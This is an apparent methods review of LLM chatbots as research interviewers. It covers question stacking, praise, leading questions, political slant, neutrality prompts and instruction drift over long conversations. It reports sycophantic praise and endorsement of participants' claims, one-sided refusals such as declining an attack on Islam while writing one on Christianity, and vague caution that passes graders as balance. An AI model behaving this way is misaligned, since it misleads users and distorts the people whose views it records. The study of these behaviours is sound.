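Many interviewer prompts tell the model to ask one question at a time. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in spoken interviews in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*. Their system, InterviewBot, is a thin layer of software around the June 2025 preview of GPT-4o for live speech. It interviewed 15 university students about their use of AI tools. Its short prompt included the sentence "Ask one question at a time and build on the participant's responses." The researchers did not refine the prompt because they wanted to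 see how the model would behave without such adjustments.

Of the bot's 428 turns, 230 contained a question, and 66 of those (28.7 percent) contained two or more. Students often answered the first question and skipped the rest, so the interviews missed information that the outline called for. Asking several questions at once also makes answers harder to compare, because each participant decides which ones to answer.

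This rate isn't directly comparable with the roughly 40 percent in the career trial, which Nepal and colleagues calculated as a share of all the chatbot's turns. By that measure, InterviewBot stacked questions in only 15.4 percent of its turns. Much of the difference may come from the medium. More than a quarter of InterviewBot's turns were acknowledgements with no question, which are common in speech and rare in a typed interview.

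The bot also mostly failed to follow the second half of the instruction, which was to build on responses. Only 21 turns, or 4.9 percent, were follow-up questions asking for an example or more detail. Most of the bot's questions moved on through the outline. The true number of follow-ups is somewhat higher because the coders labeled any turn with several questions as stacked, even if it included a follow-up. Zhang and colleagues settled their labels by discussion and did not calculate how often the two coders had agreed beforehand, so they present the shortage of follow-ups as a general finding rather than a precise rate.

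Geiecke and Jaravel also note, in a footnote to their paper on the interviewing platform, that models find the one-question rule hard to follow. Researchers sometimes make it harder by requiring many details at once. In the career trial, one activity required twelve separate details, and the chatbot often bundled questions during it, in effect reading the written questionnaire aloud. An outline that covers one detail at a time would at least remove that reason to bundle questions.

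### Praise and endorsement

The 52 percent praise figure in the career trial includes brief openers such as "Great", which made up about 40 percent of the praise that human coders found. Without them, the chatbot still praised participants in roughly a third of its turns.

Nepal and colleagues also found that the chatbot's praise depended little on what the participant had just written. It praised people in 48 to 57 percent of turns whether they had explored an option, described a bad day, revised a plan or typed fewer than ten words, and in 67 percent of turns after they committed to something. When participants had taken a position, the chatbot affirmed it 42 times as often as it challenged it.

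The chatbot praised every participant for everything, but it praised some far more often than others. One participant's chatbot offered praise in 24 percent of its turns and another's in 73 percent, which is a problem for any study that needs to treat people alike. The timing of the praise was a worse problem. When the chatbot asked participants to settle on a goal or a strategy, it included praise 45 percent of the time, often for one of the options. The amount of praise showed no link to how participants fared in the trial, but in a study of opinions it could still teach people which answers are well received.

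InterviewBot gave opinions as well as praise. When one student suggested that companies could use AI to generate data and simulate training for new employees, the bot called these "great examples" and added that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes". It then asked about possible downsides, and told the student they were right when they gave some. The bot had thus argued for AI in the workplace and agreed with an argument against it. Another student said that the bot had "spun its own, I guess, bias".

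Zhang and colleagues distinguish affirming a participant's effort from endorsing their claims. They think an interviewer may affirm effort, because encouragement keeps people talking, and they would steer the model away from endorsing claims. A study that forbids praise has to exclude both, but endorsement does more damage because it supplies an opinion. InterviewBot's prompt had no rule on either, so these replies show the model's default behavior rather than how well it follows instructions.

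Reports of good conduct depend on what the researchers count as a violation. *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (2026) found no "tone violations" in 41 interviews, although the chatbot's replies included "That's a great use-case for efficiency." The chatbot's designers wanted a short affirmative statement after each answer, so they counted that reply as a success. In a study that prohibited praise, the same transcripts would contain many violations.

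### Leading questions

Leading questions are harder to detect than praise, because whether a question introduces something new depends on everything the participant has said so far. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) looked for leading questions in interviews with 70 workers from seven professions about AI in their jobs. Half of the workers talked to the SparkMe interviewer, which plans ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue, and the other half talked to MimiTalk, in which one model supervises another. In the paper's benchmarks with simulated participants, SparkMe ran on Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-4.1-mini.

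A judge model, mR3-Qwen3-14B, scored the questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

- 1 means strongly leading. The question suggests a specific answer, and the reply raises doubt about whether the participant would have given that answer independently.
- 2 means mildly leading. The question pushes in some direction, but nothing in the reply suggests that the push worked.
- 3 to 5 are degrees of clean. At the top of the scale, the question uses only the participant's own content or universal concepts.

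The researchers merged the three grades for non-leading questions into one because they were so similar, leaving 3 as the top score. A mildly leading question loses one point and a strongly leading one loses two. SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973, so at most about 4 percent of SparkMe's questions and 3 percent of MimiTalk's were leading. The judge gave only five questions the lowest score.

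That would be an excellent result if the judge were reliable, but the five questions give some reason to doubt that it is. One from MimiTalk asks about "a recent time when an AI chat tool helped you", which presupposes that a tool had helped. One from SparkMe begins "It's great to hear you've had positive experiences" and then stacks two questions, which breaks three common rules. Yet Anugraha and colleagues describe another of the five as only mildly guiding and largely open-ended. If the judge put a mild case in the worst category, it may have misplaced others. The researchers did compare the judge with human raters, but on a different task, scoring how well interviews covered their topics.

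Human experts gave slightly lower ratings. Five researchers with PhDs read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them, and rated how well the questions avoided imposing the interviewer's assumptions. SparkMe received 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20, where 3 means occasional mildly leading wording and 4 means such wording is rare. The difference could be due to chance, but the experts also commented that MimiTalk's questions were shorter and more neutral, and that SparkMe's were sometimes wordy, multi-part or heavily framed.

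The same experts rated SparkMe much higher for building on what people had said (4.00 against 2.95) and for drawing out detail (3.85 against 2.70). There may be a trade-off, because an interviewer that paraphrases answers and asks about their implications has many more chances to distort them than one that works through a fixed list. Together, the ratings suggest that strongly leading questions are rare and that mild framing is more common than the automated scores imply.

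### Human interviewers under the same rules

These failure rates mean little without knowing how well people follow the same instructions. In the 2025 experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo conducted five interviews about politics and students conducted six. The students had heard a ten-minute presentation on interviewing, so they were beginners. Two research assistants checked every interviewer turn against the guidelines.

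The AI broke the guidelines an average of 72 times per interview and the students 64 times. But the AI's interviews were longer, at 22 minutes against 16, so it broke them at a lower rate, about 3.3 times a minute against 4 for the students. There were too few interviews to tell from either comparison who is better, but the two groups made different mistakes.

| Guideline | Share of breaches by the AI | Share by the students |
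|---|---|---|
| Restate answers to check understanding | 6% | 94% |
| Follow up surprising or unclear answers | 88% | 12% |
| Do not judge answers | 67% | 33% |
| Do not suggest answers | 25% | 75% |

The AI's judgements were usually encouraging, such as "Your definition of politics is quite insightful". The students more often suggested what respondents might say. A researcher who replaces human interviewers with this model would therefore get fewer leading questions but more praise, and these two problems may bias answers differently.

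The AI also sometimes led respondents. Student observers filled in forms during the AI interviews, and Wuttke and colleagues reproduce a complaint that the AI did not seem neutral and a remark that it "even adds points to the argument". The rule the AI followed best was to restate answers, which gives it an opportunity to add points. In one published exchange, a respondent says that a good thing about democracy is being less corrupt than other countries, and mentions a recent election in Russia. The AI's restatement contrasts this with "less transparent elections elsewhere". The respondent had not used the word "transparent", but may well have had transparency in mind.

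The researchers were surprised that the model missed follow-up questions, because it had asked them properly in earlier tests. They take this as a warning that small prompt changes can have side effects. The placement of the guidelines may also have contributed. The role description went into the system instruction, but the guidelines went into a user message, where they had no higher formal priority than the respondent's own words.

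A later comparison shows why adherence to instructions needs to be measured separately. *Can AI interview?* randomly assigned 41 students to a human interviewer or to OpenHermes 2.5, a small model that ran on the researchers' own server. Both kinds of interviewer had the same guidelines, including one question at a time, no judgement and no leading questions. On the first day, the AI repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long passages unrelated to the topic, so the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. In the remaining interviews, they found no detectable difference in how specific the students' answers were. They didn't score the interviewers' conduct, so this result doesn't show how closely either kind of interviewer followed the guidelines.

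### Models released in 2026

Most of the conduct figures above come from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which date from 2024, and InterviewBot's model dates from 2025. Tests on newer models cover simpler tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 usually kept to Eliav's short list of checkable rules, but the models that Zhan and colleagues tested often missed an exact word count. Neither test involved a conversation with a participant or measured praise or leading questions.

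The interviews that Gheyi and colleagues reported in July 2026 might have helped fill this gap, but the researchers did not systematically collect the conversations. Participants sent in summaries written by the chatbot, and a summary can't show how many questions the chatbot asked in each turn.

Newer models may praise less than GPT-4o did, or they may still praise but in subtler wording. Nepal and colleagues call their figures a dated baseline and recommend repeating the measurement when the model changes. Until someone repeats it for a given model, the 52 percent figure is a reason to test that model, not a forecast of its behavior.

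### Rewriting manner rules as countable ones

If manner rules fail without anyone noticing, researchers can replace them with rules that a reader or a program can check. Nepal and colleagues propose the following changes to the second prompt.

| Original rule | Proposed version |
|---|---|
| Do not be overly agreeable or automatically validate everything | At most one praising clause per reply, and none in a reply that asks for a decision |
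| Ask gently challenging questions | A second model writes one counterpoint per session, and the researchers log how many the participant receives |
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | No change |

They add that the chatbot should ask for a decision only once and accept "I'm not sure" as an answer. They base this rule on their finding that participants who were asked to decide more often ended the trial with more doubts about their careers.

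The rule on praise is easy to check but too lenient for a neutral chatbot. It allows one compliment in every reply, whereas GPT-4o praised people in only about half of its turns under the original wording. Researchers who want no praise should set the limit at zero, for instance by requiring each reply to contain only the question. The sample prompt in the previous section takes this approach.

A ban on leading questions is harder to turn into a checkable rule. A researcher could require every follow-up question to quote a few words from the participant's last answer, and a program could check for the quotation. But "You said your uncle sold the flat, so was rent control to blame?" would pass, even though it suggests an answer. A limit of one question mark per message would similarly allow "What happened, and how did you feel about it?", which contains two questions. Countable rules like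 these catch obvious breaches, but a human reader or an annotator model has to find the rest.

A model may also obey the new rules no better than the old ones. Compliance with the one-question rule could be counted from the start, yet GPT-4o regularly broke it in both typed and spoken conversations. Nepal and colleagues have not tested their rewrites and write that they "cannot promise that rewritten rules will work better", though they do expect that someone will notice when the rules fail. The stricter versions suggested here are also untested. A proper test would randomly assign participants from one population to the old or the new wording, keep the model and every other instruction the same, and count the praise in both groups.

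## Whether instructions can remove political slant

A chatbot can follow countable rules, such as asking one question at a time and never praising anyone, and still favour one side of a political argument. It may describe one party's policy by its aims and the other's by its drawbacks, or answer a liberal's question more fully than a conservative's. Checking whether the chatbot followed these rules reveals little of this slant, and participants who see only their own conversation can't compare it with others. Researchers usually rely on a sentence in the system prompt, such as "remain neutral", to prevent slant.

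### What slant does to participants

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and the researchers set the slant by adding text in front of every input. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, before and after using the chatbot to learn about them. In the other, they played a mayor dividing leftover city money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, asked the chatbot for feedback, and then divided it again.

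The slanted chatbots influenced people in both parties. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot shifted Democrats and Republicans almost equally, with regression coefficients of 1.44 and 1.42 relative to the neutral chatbot. This means the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were roughly four times as high (e^1.44 ≈ 4.2). In the budget task, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Participants sent only about five messages on average. Just over half of those with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and the researchers found no evidence that recognising it reduced its influence.

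The neutral chatbot's results are a concern for anyone designing a control arm. When Fisher and colleagues tested it on the Political Compass, a questionnaire of political statements to agree or disagree with, it declined to take a position on 76 percent of them. Yet on topics that liberals usually support, it moved participants from both parties in the liberal direction, about as far as the liberal chatbot did. The researchers suggest that partisans have no settled views on such obscure issues. Any plain description of the Lacey Act, a 1900 law against trade in illegally taken wildlife, may also make it sound sensible. Because the experiment had no group without a chatbot, it can't separate a slant in the neutral chatbot from the effect of reading about the topic.

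In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar problem with a more familiar topic. Their 336 participants rated on an eight-point scale whether the United States should spend less or more on defence, both before and after exchanging at least six messages with a chatbot. The paper names the model as GPT-4-turbo in one place and GPT-4o in another.

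| Chatbot | Average change in preferred defence spending |
|---|---|
| Argued for a decrease | −0.44 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| Argued for an increase | +0.18 |

The group that heard arguments for an increase differed clearly from the neutral group (p = 0.009), but the group that heard arguments for a decrease did not (p = 0.41). If the neutral group is a sound baseline, only the arguments for more spending worked. But the neutral chatbot may itself have nudged people towards cuts. Chance could explain the drop in its group, which was too small to pass the study's strict significance threshold, but the instructions gave the chatbot a lot of freedom to influence them. Wise and colleagues told the model to discuss why the choice matters, to "Steer the conversation subtly but remain neutral", and to guide people with balanced questions. To steer a conversation, a model has to decide what to bring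 up. Several people in the neutral group described education and public health as better uses of the money, and if the chatbot raised those subjects first, its balanced questions contained an argument for cuts.

Even an imperfect neutral arm is still worth having. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 ended up wanting more defence spending, which the researchers interpret as a backfire effect. But 9 of the 35 conservatives in the neutral arm also moved that way, so the arguments may not have caused much of the apparent backfire. A fourth arm with no chatbot, or with a chatbot that discusses something non-political, would have helped settle both questions.

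### Asking for opposite things

Slant is hard to see in a single reply, so testers use paired prompts. They ask a model for the same thing on behalf of two opposing sides and compare the results. A tester might request a persuasive essay in favour of rent control and then one against it. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it is slanted.

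Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were equally helpful, and the company calls the share of pairs that passed "even-handedness".

| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI's | 96% |
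| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta's | 66% |

The best-scoring model had no system prompt and the worst-scoring model had one. Because these are different models, the table can't show how a prompt affects any one of them. Anthropic writes that its prompt can make a substantial difference but is "not a foolproof method". It doesn't give scores for the same model with and without the prompt.

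That prompt is still a useful source of wording. It includes instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms rather than loaded ones, represent several perspectives where people disagree about facts or values, and make the best case for a viewpoint when a user asks for it. An interviewer needs only the first two. Anthropic wrote the prompt for its Claude website and app, and researchers who use the model through the developer interface don't get it unless they add it themselves.

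OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) varied the tone of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on whether the model dismissed the user's view, amplified it, gave opinions of its own, covered one side more fully or refused without good reason. GPT-4o scored 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than earlier models. Answers to calm questions showed little or no bias. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

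This is a problem for a study because participants choose their own words. Someone who writes angrily about border policy may get a more opinionated chatbot than someone who holds the same view and writes calmly. If one camp is angrier than the other, the chatbot may therefore treat the two differently. OpenAI did not compare system prompts either. The two companies' results suggest that recent models are fairly balanced in ordinary exchanges, but they do not show how much more balance a researcher's instruction can add.

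### The same model with and without the instruction

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same requests twice, once with no system prompt and once with Anthropic's. The requests covered 50 pairs of left-coded and right-coded subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. The researchers asked the model how good, how bad, how right and how wrong each subject is, with five phrasings of each question, which makes 1,000 pairs of replies.

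GPT-5.5 scored the replies in two ways. For "sentiment consistency", it compared the two replies in each pair for differences in framing, using a list of 38 techniques such as loaded words and hedging only one side's claims. For "helpfulness consistency", it rated how fully each reply did what the user had asked.

| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 39.3% | 50.8% |
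| Helpfulness consistency | 64.3% | 52.4% |
| Average of the two | 51.8% | 51.6% |

Phan and colleagues conclude that prompting alone doesn't remove covert bias, and a symmetry score of about half the maximum supports this. Their further point, that the prompt left overall consistency essentially unchanged, is weaker because that measure is an average that counts a point of symmetry the same as a point of helpfulness, and few researchers would value the two equally.

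The name "helpfulness consistency" is also misleading, because the judge grades each reply separately and the score is the average grade. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would get 50 percent, and so would a model that half-helped both. The fall from 64.3 to 52.4 percent therefore means that Opus 4.7 did less of what users asked, mainly because fully helpful replies became partly helpful. It is not evidence that the prompt made the model treat the two sides less equally.

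Whether the loss matters depends on the chatbot's job. A chatbot that interviews participants should never tell them how bad socialism is, so a prompt that makes it less likely to do so does not harm the study. The same prompt would be a problem for a discussion partner that has to present strong arguments for both sides, because its arguments would probably become weaker.

The same model can score much better on another test. Opus 4.7 scored 90 percent for even-handedness when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's paired prompts on it, but only 39.3 percent for symmetry of framing on their own test. Anthropic's grader mainly checks whether both sides get comparable help, while Phan and colleagues' grader looks for dozens of subtle differences. Anthropic acknowledges that the more dimensions a test includes, the fewer models will pass. A neutrality score is therefore hard to interpret unless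 the paper names the test.

Phan and colleagues improved both symmetry and helpfulness by retraining the model. They rewarded Qwen3-14B, a small open model, for balanced and helpful replies to about 1,000 prompts. Its symmetry rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 percent, so the trade-off that came with the system prompt isn't inevitable. But a research team can only do this with a model it can train. The reward also drew on the same list of techniques as the test, which would inflate the result somewhat, though the retrained model also did well on Anthropic's pairs, where its score rose from 82 to 98 percent.

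How well an instruction works also depends on the underlying model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B with an instruction to be unbiased scored 82 percent on Anthropic's pairs. After ordinary further training on partisan articles, it scored about 50 percent. The version without further training refused more often than the others, in 8.7 percent of replies. The researchers didn't test that version without the instruction, so we don't know how much the instruction contributed to its 82 percent score.

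### How caution passes for balance

A model can treat both sides identically by giving neither side any information. If it answers every political request by saying that the issue is complex and reasonable people disagree, a judge comparing the replies will find no difference in framing. Claude 3 Opus came close to this in Phan and colleagues' tests of older models. It had the highest symmetry score of any model they had not trained themselves, at 48.6 percent, and the lowest helpfulness score, at 24.4 percent.

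Automated graders can pass a pair of replies as even-handed when it isn't. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts and sometimes passed pairs in which one reply only acknowledged that the issue was complex, without engaging with the request. Claude failed those pairs. The disagreement was largest for Llama 4, which means that the choice of grader matters most for the models researchers have most reason to worry about.

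A model also shows slant when it is cautious about only one side. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for the same attack on Christianity and Islam. It wrote a long critique of Christianity under ten headings, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a more guarded critique of specific laws and movements. A participant who asked about only one religion would probably have found the chatbot responsible if that religion was Islam and frank if it was Christianity.

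A vague instruction such as "remain neutral" doesn't specify whether the model should be balanced or merely careful. Song and colleagues used a rule requiring one argument per side. This rule is harder to satisfy with a vague answer, and a reader can check whether both arguments are there, but they may not be equally good. A researcher could also require each argument to give a specific reason and the two to be about the same length, though none of these studies tested such a rule against the vaguer wording.

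### What readers notice

The best evidence in favour of neutral instructions comes from a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, described in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Democrats saw it less strongly.

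The researchers prompted the models with one instruction to take a neutral stance on open questions of the kind a study participant might well ask. People found the resulting answers less biased and of higher quality. They also trusted the answers more and were more willing to use the model that had produced them.

The neutral answers more often contained words like "complex" and "careful consideration". Phan and colleagues list "It's a complex and sensitive issue" as an example of evasive language, so the same sentence could raise a reply's score with ordinary readers and lower it with their judge. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Readers rated answers to ordinary questions, where acknowledging disagreement is informative, while the judge rated replies to one-sided requests, where acknowledging disagreement can be a way of avoiding the task.

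Perceived bias matters whether or not the chatbot is slanted, because participants who sense it may argue with an interviewer or hold back their views. But a chatbot that seems neutral may still influence people, as the GPT-3.5 experiment showed, where almost half of those with a slanted chatbot failed to identify the slant. Hall also warns that people may see an accurate statement as biased, and calls neutrality "not a panacea". A researcher who adjusts a prompt until nobody complains may end up with a chatbot that treats settled facts as matters of opinion.

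### Neutral in one language, slanted in another

Most of this evidence is in English and concerns American politics, but researchers run interview studies in many countries. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking for neutral text produces the same balance in different languages. They used 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For every combination, they had the model write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They trained a simple classifier to tell that model's "for" passages from its "against" passages in that language, and used it to place the neutral passages on a scale from −1 to +1. The model's own passages define both ends of the scale, so the method needs no outside definition of the political centre.

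The political slant of the neutral passages varied with the language. Of the variation that the researchers could attribute to language, topic or model, 62 percent involved the language and only 12 percent involved the model. No language leaned consistently in one direction. Almost all of the language's effect depended on the topic, so a researcher can't correct for it with a single adjustment such as "be slightly more conservative in Spanish".

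Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompts, producing one translation per phrase, and a different translation might have given different results. The classifier also agreed only loosely with human raters on single passages (correlations of 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between the humans), though it did better on averages for whole topics. Despite these limits, the finding is solid enough to rule out relying on an English test of a prompt for a study in German and French.

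The wording of the request was an even larger source of variation. Differences among the ten prompts within a single combination of model, language and topic accounted for 88 percent of all the variation, and setting the temperature to zero didn't change that. Two researchers who write "on the topic of immigration" and "about immigration" may therefore get passages that differ in political slant. So may two participants who ask the same question in different words, and the system prompt can't control their wording.

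An automated judge found that all 11 models leaned in the same direction on gender, immigration and climate change. It rated between 25 and 40 percent of the for-and-against pairs on these topics uneven, compared with 14.5 percent of pairs overall. Other judges gave different overall rates but picked out the same topics. Researchers who study migration attitudes, as Wuttke and colleagues did in Germany, therefore can't expect to avoid the imbalance by switching models.

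### Partisan structure under balanced answers

A model may give balanced answers because it has no partisan leanings or because it has learned not to express them. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined the internal activity of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to see which was true. She used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in that activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. She then gave 84 sentence openings to the model's chat version and to its base version, a text predictor that had not yet been trained to be an assistant.

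The base version often took sides. It continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the conservative think tank's own voice, and it completed a sentence about abortion access as an advocate would. The chat version described the foundation from the outside and listed arguments for and against abortion access. Its scores along the partisan direction spanned about 0.40, compared with 1.75 for the base version. The direction was still present in the chat version, however. In earlier experiments that Tam summarises, artificially strengthening activity along it made the chat model's text more partisan, though sometimes in favour of the party opposite to the one intended.

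Participants can't manipulate a model's internals this way. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and Tam found the direction in the chat version, so comparisons with the base version's scores are only approximate. Still, the result suggests that a system prompt can at best hide partisan associations. If extensive training doesn't erase them, instructions that leave the model's weights unchanged won't either. Tam suspects that partisan text could return if a model infers a user's party and tailors its answers to it. This would be a particular risk in interviews, where people reveal their politics as they talk.

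The question's format may also determine whether a lean appears. Political quizzes, which have often shown a left-wing bias in language models, make the model agree or disagree with a statement, whereas Tam's sentence openings allowed it to set out several views. A participant can force such a choice by writing "Just tell me, yes or no". An interviewer prompt with a scripted reply to requests for the model's opinion handles this better than a general instruction to be balanced.

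### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Jillian Fisher, who led the GPT-3.5 experiment, has since co-written *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), which argues that neutrality is unattainable for several reasons. Neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility, and the middle ground between left and right is also a political position. Staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. Nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and intentions are hidden. Training data and human feedback also carry biases, and because a model's output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply.

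These arguments are convincing against a chatbot that is neutral about everything, but a study needs only a narrower kind of neutrality. An interviewer that asks "What do you think about rent control?" assumes that the subject is worth discussing, but it makes the same assumption with supporters and opponents. The point about silence has some force when the interviewer lets a participant's false statement pass. However, the interview is meant to record what people believe, so the researcher can correct the error afterwards.

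The claim that nobody can verify neutrality is weakest when applied to experiments. Researchers can measure a chatbot's effects without knowing the model's intentions by randomly assigning some people to use no chatbot. They would have to look at each political group separately, because liberals and conservatives could move in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. They should also test many conversations, because the replies vary randomly.

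The objection about the middle ground is harder to answer. Someone has to decide which positions a balanced chatbot presents, and that choice can't be calculated. Wise and colleagues' neutral chatbot discussed increasing or decreasing the military budget, which makes keeping it unchanged seem like a less important option. The results also vary across languages, which supports the objection because it suggests that models have no fixed midpoint to return to.

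Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four of them apply to single replies, and they suit different tasks.

| Approximation | What the chatbot does | Use in a study |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Suits an interviewer that a participant asks for an opinion |
| Avoidance | Offers related information without answering | Risky, because even a plain fact can seem like an endorsement |
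| Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable views | Suits a discussion partner, if the researcher specifies the views |
| Output transparency | Labels its answer as biased | Weak protection, since people who noticed a slant were still influenced |

Another of the eight, which the paper calls uniform neutrality, comes closest to treating every participant alike. It requires a model's answer to a question x to stay about the same whatever information it has about the person asking, or M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where K and L are two sets of information about users. Researchers can test this in a pilot with paired prompts, without settling where the political centre lies. They can ask the same question after a remark that identifies the participant as a supporter of rent control and again after one that identifies an opponent, then compare the replies. A chatbot that adapts its arguments to each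 person will fail this test even if each conversation looks balanced, whereas an interviewer that asks both people the same open question may pass.

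## How instructions weaken over a long conversation, and what reminders restore

A chatbot that follows its system prompt closely at the start of an interview may follow it less closely by the end. Researchers call this drift. In the career-reflection trial, GPT-4o kept to its length limit less often as sessions went on. Even small lapses are a problem for neutrality, because the chatbot then conducts the late part of the interview differently from the early part. Drift also affects participants unequally, since someone who talks for forty turns experiences more of it than someone who stops after ten.

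### Drift within eight rounds

In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message from each copy per round. One copy played the chatbot and the other played the user, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French" for the chatbot. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and had the chatbot answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, here by checking whether it was in French.

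Across 200 such conversations, Llama 2 Chat 70B followed its instructions less as the conversation went on, and the decline was significant within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 also drifted. The chatbot also began to follow the simulated user's system prompt, which it had never seen. If the simulated user had instructions to be joyful, the chatbot became more joyful too, presumably because it had read many joyful messages. A chatbot interviewer might pick up a participant's tone in the same way. If supporters of a policy were cheerful and opponents were angry, it would then speak to the two groups in different tones.

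Both models are now old, and the benchmark's 100 system prompts covered simple things like language, answer format and character. The result is best read as an early finding on drift, and researchers can't use it to predict how fast a current model will drift.

### The system prompt's share of attention

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism that determines how much each piece of earlier text influences the next word. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, the model spreads a fixed amount of attention over all the earlier tokens, so the weights always add up to 1. If it spread them evenly, the system prompt's share would be

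share = P / (P + t),

where P is the number of tokens in the system prompt and t is the number in the conversation so far. Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens and each question adds 100 tokens together with its answer. The prompt's share is 50 percent after five questions, 25 percent after fifteen and 14 percent after thirty. The instructions are all still there, but they make up less and less of what the model reads.

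Real models spread their attention unevenly. Li and colleagues tracked one attention head (one of many attention calculations the model runs in parallel) in Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly constant while the chatbot wrote a message, then dropped sharply between turns. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the chatbot's own words stay close to the system prompt in the model's internal representation, but the user's words can fall anywhere. If that is right, a participant's long answers weaken the prompt more than the chatbot's own long messages do.

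This evidence shows only that attention to the system prompt and obedience fell together. A better test is to raise the attention and see whether obedience recovers. Li and colleagues did this with split-softmax, a method that raises the prompt's share of attention to a power k between 0 and 1 and scales down the rest to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 14 percent becomes 37 percent. Llama 2 Chat 70B then followed its instructions better. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped. Both methods lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, and applying them more strongly lowered it further. When the drop in score was similar, repeating the prompt worked better than split-softmax in the later rounds and worse in the early ones.

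Split-softmax requires access to the model's internal calculations. Researchers who use a commercial model through its API don't have that access, so they can use only the other method, repeating the text.

### Boosting attention in small models

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, examined more directly how much of a prompt remains inside a model. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed both with the same text, and measured how far apart the model's internal states were. Because the later text was identical, any difference must come from the prompts. In trained models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the length of the shared text and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. With α = 0.6, text ten times as long leaves about a quarter of the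 difference (10^(−0.6) ≈ 0.25).

Xiang then boosted attention to the prompt by an amount that grew with the length of the text. In Pythia-160m, a boost large enough to cancel the dilution if attention were spread evenly removed most of the decay, but it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity by 16.1 percent. Half that boost raised perplexity by 2.6 percent and slowed the decay moderately. An equally strong boost to a different stretch of text slowed the decay much less, which suggests that the improvement came from the extra attention to the prompt.

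The tests on actual instructions used two small chat models with a system prompt to answer only in French.

| Test | Without boost | With boost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, one long answer: fully in French | 31% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one long answer: fully in French | 84% | 94–100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight turns with a user who writes English: French throughout | 78% | 84–91% |

The eight-turn test is the closest to an interview and has the weakest result. It had only 32 conversations per condition, and Xiang describes the differences as trends. Boosting attention to the prompt by a constant amount also worked about as well as increasing the boost over the conversation, so the benefit came from more attention to the prompt in general.

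The boost also made the larger chat model more likely to discuss the instruction itself. In its long single answers, the share that began doing so rose from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent. This would be embarrassing in a study, where an interviewer might tell a participant that it has been asked not to praise them. Much of this text was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In the eight-turn conversations, the extra discussion of the instruction was mostly confined to the first reply.

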